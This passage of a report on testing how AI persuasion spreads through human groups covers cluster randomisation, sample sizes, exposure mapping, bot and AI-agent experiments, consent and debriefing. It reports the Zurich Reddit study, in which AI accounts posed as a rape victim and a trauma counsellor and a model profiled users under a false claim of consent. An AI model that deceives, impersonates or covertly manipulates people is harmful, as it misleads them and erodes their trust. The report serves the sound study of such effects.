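7. Calculate margins of error from whole runs. Usman and Williamson's trials produced 35,616 posts, but their analysis rests on 112 matched sets of trials, because posts within a trial influence one another.
8. Save every message, who saw it and every opinion, so that others can rescore the runs.
9. Compare the size of the direct effect, and how quickly the group converges, with results from people before applying the score to a human population.

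## Running the test with groups of people

Nobody can reset people's beliefs between campaigns, so a test on people needs many separate groups. The tester has to decide how to assign them, how many to recruit and what their members must agree to.

### Why chance has to assign whole groups

Most experiments randomise individuals and compare the treated with the untreated. This fails when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome, which statisticians call *interference*. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (Aronow, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with Haushofer and Shapiro's cash-transfer experiment in Kenya. They picked villages at random, gave about $400 to a randomly chosen half of the households in each, and measured consumption three years later.

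| Households | Average consumption per month |
|---|---|
| Received cash | $235 |
| Neighbours in the same villages, no cash | $188 |
| Villages where nobody received cash | $217 |

Compared with villages that got no cash, recipients consumed $18 more a month and their neighbours consumed $29 less. Comparing recipients only with their neighbours would suggest that the cash raised consumption by $47 a month. Average consumption in the villages with transfers was $211, slightly lower than in the villages without them.

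With persuasion, comparing contacted and uncontacted residents of the same town probably understates the effect. Suppose a system contacts half of a town, the contacted residents move 10 points, and their conversations move everyone else 6 points. Comparing the two halves gives an effect of 4 points, although the town has moved by 8. Measuring the full 8 points requires a comparison with towns that had no campaign.

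The groups also have to be separate. If residents of a campaign town talk to residents of a no-campaign town, the baseline moves too. This risk is smaller with strangers in separate online groups than with neighbouring villages.

### Friends who would have agreed anyway

Watching a town and recording whether people change their minds after their friends do would not be enough to show influence, though it would be cheaper than running the test. People tend to form ties with others like themselves, which is called *homophily*, and friends who share a trait may change their minds for the same reason without influencing each other.

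Suppose half the residents drive to work, and 80% of each person's friends are in the same half. After a month of traffic jams, 70% of the drivers and 20% of the others come to support the bypass, without anyone discussing it. A resident whose friend came to support it still has a 53% chance of having done so too, compared with 38% for a resident whose friend did not. An observer could easily mistake the 15-point gap for influence.

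In this example, comparing drivers only with drivers would remove the gap. In a real town, the observer would have to know and measure every trait that friends share and that affects their views. Random assignment avoids this because, if chance decides whether the system contacts Anna's friend, the contact is unrelated to how either of them gets to work.

### How many groups

The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Let d be that effect divided by the standard deviation of people's beliefs. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, each condition needs about

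n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people, if their answers are independent. With d = 0.2, which is 5 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, this gives 392.

Members of a group who talk to one another don't give independent answers. The *within-group correlation*, ρ, is the share of the total variation in beliefs that lies between groups instead of within them. With m people per group, the required number of people rises by a factor called the *design effect*:

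1 + (m − 1)ρ.

| People per group | Within-group correlation | Design effect | Groups per condition | People per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 39 | 780 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 95 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5.95 | 24 | 2,400 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 82 | 8,200 |

Making groups larger reduces the number needed per condition, but never below 392 × ρ, which is 20 groups at a correlation of 0.05 and 79 at 0.2. Chin and colleagues make the same point about the first Honduras seeding trial, whose effective sample may have been as small as its 32 villages.

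The correlation is also hard to predict because influence raises it. Strangers assigned to groups at random start with a correlation near zero, and as they talk, the members of each group converge on their group's own view. A pilot should therefore measure the correlation at the end of the discussion.

The crossed design has six campaigns and a no-campaign condition. With groups of 20, it needs 273 groups (5,460 people) at the lower correlation and 665 groups (13,300 people) at the higher one. These samples are large enough to detect only differences of 5 points or more. In the design's worked example, greedy seeds beat random seeds by 2 points when the AI wrote the messages. Detecting that difference takes about 239 groups per condition at the lower correlation.

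Adjusting for participants' opening beliefs can reduce the number of groups needed. If opening beliefs correlate at 0.8 with final beliefs, the adjustment removes 64% of the variation in final beliefs and cuts the number of groups from 239 to about 86, provided the remaining variation is no more correlated within groups than the original. The tester can also drop the human writers from the group test and compare their messages with the AI's in one-to-one experiments. That leaves four conditions: no campaign, and AI messages sent to random, greedy or AI-chosen seeds. However, the group test then no longer shows whether the AI's messages survive retelling better than a human's.

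### Who heard it from whom

Comparing whole groups gives the total effect of a campaign. To separate the direct effect from the relayed effect, the tester needs an *exposure mapping*, a rule that sorts people by what reached them. Aronow and colleagues describe a simple one with four categories: the persuader contacted the person and at least one of her neighbours, only the person, one or more neighbours but not the person, or none of them.

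Comparing the raw averages of these categories would mislead, because well-connected people are more likely to have a contacted neighbour. The next table shows the chances for two members of the seven-household building if the persuader visits two households at random.

| Whom the persuader visits | Anna (three ties) | Greta (one tie) |
|---|---|---|
| Her and a neighbour | 14% | 5% |
| Her only | 14% | 24% |
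| A neighbour only | 57% | 24% |
| Neither | 14% | 48% |

The tester made the random draw, so they know these probabilities and can correct the imbalance by dividing each answer by its probability. When only a neighbour got a visit, Anna's answer counts 1.75 times (1/0.57) and Greta's 4.2 times (1/0.24). After this weighting, the relayed effect is the difference between the "neighbour only" and "neither" categories, and the direct effect is the difference between "her only" and "neither".

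The mapping has to be right, though. If news of the heat pump reaches Greta from Dirk through Elsa, she is classified as "neither" even though she has heard the case. The mapping can be checked by comparing people in the "neither" category with similar people in the no-campaign groups, since both should have the same average belief.

The weights also work only if the contacts are chosen at random. If a system always visits Anna and Elsa, there is no building where Anna goes without a visit, so nobody can estimate what a visit to her adds. One remedy is to have the system nominate six people and then draw three of them at random. This weakens its targeting somewhat, so it is better done in extra groups than in the main comparison.

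Some people also won't talk to the system, and those who do may have unusual friends. Aronow and colleagues describe how Nickerson handled this problem in a study of voter turnout. Canvassers visited households with two registered voters and urged whoever opened the door either to vote or to recycle. Nickerson then compared turnout among the housemates who had not come to the door. Both sets of housemates lived with someone who opens doors to canvassers, so any difference had to come from the message. An AI test can do the same by offering some groups a conversation about an unrelated subject.

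This design shows that one housemate influenced another, but not how. The person who answered the door might have decided to vote and then persuaded the housemate, or might only have mentioned the visit. The difference matters little for scoring a campaign but a lot for predicting what happens two or three steps further on, because only people who have changed their own minds are likely to keep arguing the case.

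### Several strategies from one trial

Testing with groups of people is expensive, so it would help to learn about several seeding strategies from one trial. Chin and colleagues show that this can be done, because a set of seeds chosen by one strategy could often have been chosen by another. The result is then evidence about both strategies.

Suppose a tester visits one random household in each of many buildings like Anna's, so that every household has a one-in-seven chance of being chosen. Picking a random neighbour of a random household instead would select Elsa 2.5 times as often and Frank a third as often. To estimate how that second strategy would have done, the tester reuses the same results, giving buildings where Elsa was visited a weight of 2.5 and buildings where Frank was visited a weight of one third. Dividing the weighted total by the sum of the weights makes the estimate more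 stable but introduces a small bias.

In simulations on village networks from China, this method cut the standard error by 39% to 55% compared with a simple difference in averages. Achieving the same gain by enlarging the trial would require adding 1.7 to 4 villages for every village already in it. Chin and colleagues also calculate that, with two seeds per village, a trial using only random seeding in 150 villages would compare random people with random friends as precisely as an ordinary trial in about 386 villages. The calculation assumes that the choice of seeds doesn't affect the outcome, and the advantage shrinks as the number of seeds grows.

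The method rests on assumptions that a tester has to check:

- Villages don't influence one another.
- A strategy matters only through the people it selects, so nobody may announce it.
- Every seed set on which the strategies differ must have had some chance of selection in the trial. The Malawi trial fails here, because its four fixed rules allowed at most four seed sets in each village.

The last condition seriously limits tests of an AI system. A group of 20 has 1,140 possible sets of three seeds. If the greedy algorithm or the AI always picks the same set, random seeding will almost never produce it, and the few groups where it does will be weighted very heavily. Reweighting is therefore useful for comparing strategies that can pick many different sets, such as seeding random people or their random friends, but greedy and AI-chosen seeds need to be tested in separate groups.

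Small trials need extra care because, in simulations with 50 villages, the 90% intervals sometimes contained the true difference noticeably less than 90% of the time. Chin and colleagues suggest a test that doesn't depend on large numbers. The researcher assumes that the choice of seeds made no difference, redraws the seeds many times by the trial's own rules, and checks how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the one observed.

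### Automated and planted participants

No one has yet run the full test on people, but researchers have planted people or bots in human groups and measured the effects.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it, gaining money if the names matched and losing it if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added people who always used a different name.

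The experiment used five pairs of groups, with the planted minority below 25% in one group and at 25% or more in the other. When the minority was below 25%, an average of 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name at the end. When it was 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of them were using it. In one pair, the failed and successful minorities differed in size by one person.

A jump like this would complicate a test of persuasion, because a system given slightly too few contacts would score almost nothing, while the same system with one more might score close to the maximum. The tester should therefore vary the number of contacts between groups. Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not universal, so the exact threshold won't carry over. Their participants also earned money by matching, and could switch names without believing anything new.

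In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019) studied people's positions in a network as well as their numbers. They had 2,520 people play a voting game in groups of 24, each split into two parties of 12. For four minutes, each player could watch a running poll of a few others and change their vote. If a party got more than 60% of the vote, its members earned four times as much as the losers. If neither did, nobody earned anything.

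When every player's poll showed three people from each party, each party won about a quarter of the games and the rest ended in deadlock. The researchers then placed six bots that always voted for one party where they would sway as many undecided players as possible. That party's average vote share rose to 53%, an increase unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). However, the party did not win detectably more often (p = 0.2). When both parties had well-placed bots, every game ended in deadlock.

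The result on wins again shows that a threshold can miss an effect that is visible in the average. It is harder to say how much of the 3-point gain came from placement, because the researchers ran no games with one party's bots in random positions. As in the naming game, they measured what people did for money, not what people believed.

More recent experiments use language models. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents, and told them that the agents were AI. The arguments were the same in all three conditions, with multiple agents taking turns to present them. When the agents disagreed with the participant, people who talked with three agents moved 0.51 points toward the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who talked with one moved 0.16 points away from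 it. Five agents were no more effective than three, and more people rejected their arguments.

In Usman and Williamson's simulations, by contrast, four accounts had at most a small advantage over one. The simulated agents saw one opposing post at a time, whereas Song and colleagues' participants faced the whole panel at once and said they felt pressure to fit in. That could explain why the results differ, but so could the small sample of about 30 people per condition. The number of agents also made no detectable difference when the topic was self-driving cars. A test with people should at least fix the number of accounts or vary it deliberately.

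In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) mixed people and AI agents in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape and earned more the closer their descriptions were. The agents had no instructions to persuade anyone. The next table shows how similar the group's descriptions were in the last round.

| Share of AI agents | People in the group | Final similarity, compared with the all-human group |
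|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 21 | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 16 | 23% lower |
| 50% | 12 | 15% lower |
| 75% | 6 | 4% higher |

When agents made up a third or more of the group, people moved towards the agents' way of describing the shape more than the agents moved towards the people's. Groups with 75% agents agreed on descriptions such as lists of triangles and squares, while mostly human groups saw a sitting rabbit. But people in the 75% groups were less satisfied with the final description than people in groups with few agents, which was not apparent from the messages alone.

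The pattern needs to be replicated. The headcounts are consistent with one group for each share of agents, so the dip in the middle could be peculiar to two groups. Small p-values don't rule this out, because with one group per condition there is no way to estimate how much groups differ by chance.

### The Reddit experiment

In the best-known attempt to measure AI persuasion in an existing community, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView without asking its users for permission. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 "deltas", which users award when a reply has changed their view.

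In a secret experiment on Reddit, researchers used accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that a second AI model used people's posting histories to infer their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. The researchers falsely told that model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent.

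The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only afterwards. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they argue that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they checked every comment for harm before posting it, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The moderators replied that nobody had asked them and that the accounts had manipulated members rather than just observing them. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell, objected that the experiment had harmed the forum because members may no longer trust that they are talking to people.

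The study's oversight also drew objections. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* notes that the study went further than the values-based arguments the ethics board had originally approved. The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

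The lead researcher received a formal warning. The university at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the insights important, but the researchers decided not to publish. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that they also apologised. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and Zurich's data protection commissioner told SWI swissinfo.ch that profiling users might have broken the law. The university said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

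The experiment would also have been a poor test of group influence. Its comments earned one delta for every 13 posted, but that count doesn't show how many a person's comments would have earned in the same threads. Users also give deltas publicly, on a forum that encourages them, and a delta doesn't measure what the other readers came to believe.

Research without consent is sometimes acceptable. An interview in Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, gives the usual conditions: the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method could answer the question, and the knowledge gained justifies the research. Researchers must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Research in a community also needs the agreement of whoever runs the community. The second condition would be hard to meet in a covert test of group persuasion, since tests with consenting groups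 can answer most of the questions a benchmark is meant to answer.

### A test that people can agree to

The tester needs consent from everyone the campaign might reach, not only the seeds, because the test also measures effects passed on from person to person. This makes existing clubs and offices difficult to use. If each member independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, all 20 members of a group will agree only 12% of the time. It is easier to recruit strangers who have already consented. The tester can then decide who sees whose messages, and so knows the network exactly.

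The human experiment in *DEBATE* is a useful template for the no-campaign groups. Participants recruited online rated a statement on a slider, wrote a short post giving their view, talked to other participants over three rounds, and rated the statement again. The whole process took less than half an hour. A test of spread would need to run the same steps over one or two weeks, so that the people the system contacts have time to talk to others.

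The consent form can be truthful without revealing which group members are AIs. In the shape-description experiment, participants learned that any partner could be a person or an AI, and that their session might contain no AI. The form for a persuasion test should add that an AI might argue for a position assigned to it. Groups with and without a campaign should get identical wording so that they are equally suspicious. The system should use only information that participants have agreed to share, and must not invent a life story for itself.

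The choice of claim is the main protection against harm. One option is a low-stakes question with reasonable arguments on both sides, such as whether a fictional town should build a bypass. The system can then argue either side, but people hold such opinions loosely, so their opinions may shift more than they would about a real bypass. Another option is an accurate claim that many people doubt. Nobody then ends up with a false belief, but the system can argue only one side.

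Messages can use false arguments to support an accurate claim, as the one-to-one experiments showed, so the tester should check them before they go out. Checking slows the system down and may make it less persuasive, so the tester should apply the same check to every campaign and report how many messages the check blocked.

Researchers should debrief participants straight after the last measurement of whether changes in belief have persisted. Participants learn which accounts were AI, which side those accounts argued and why, and which of the accounts' statements were wrong. They also see the best arguments for the other side and can withdraw their data. Anyone who leaves early should get the same information at once.

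A follow-up some weeks later should check that the debriefing worked by comparing the campaign groups with the no-campaign groups, who should receive the same balanced material and answer the same questions. With 39 groups of 20 in each condition and a within-group correlation of 0.05, the 95% interval for the remaining difference is about 3.5 points either way on the 100-point scale, so even a measured difference of zero would not rule out a small lasting effect. This is another reason to avoid claims that could hurt anyone who goes on believing them. If a clear difference remains, the tester should send a fuller correction and measure again.

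### What consent puts out of reach

Testing a consenting group can't show how people respond to an AI when they have no reason to suspect one. Knowing that an AI might be present could bias the results substantially, and the direction of the bias is uncertain. In the shape-description experiment, participants in groups with a low or medium share of agents were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, but in one-to-one political conversations an AI label made almost no difference. The tester can measure part of the bias by varying how prominently the notice appears, but every version tells people that an AI might be present.

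The design also leaves out competition for attention, because participants have agreed to read the messages. Strangers in a temporary group have no existing friendships or feuds, and no reason to worry about what the others will think of them next year. In real communities, these pressures could make beliefs harder to change, or make a belief spread faster once respected members hold it.

The test also can't include the most worrying campaigns, such as those that spread false health claims or try to keep people from voting. Records of real covert campaigns can help here, because a platform that removes the accounts can see who read their posts and what those readers wrote afterwards. But the operators chose their audience, and the readers chose whom to follow. Nobody assigned readers to the posts at random, so the records can't easily separate people whom the campaign persuaded from people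 who would have come to agree with it anyway.
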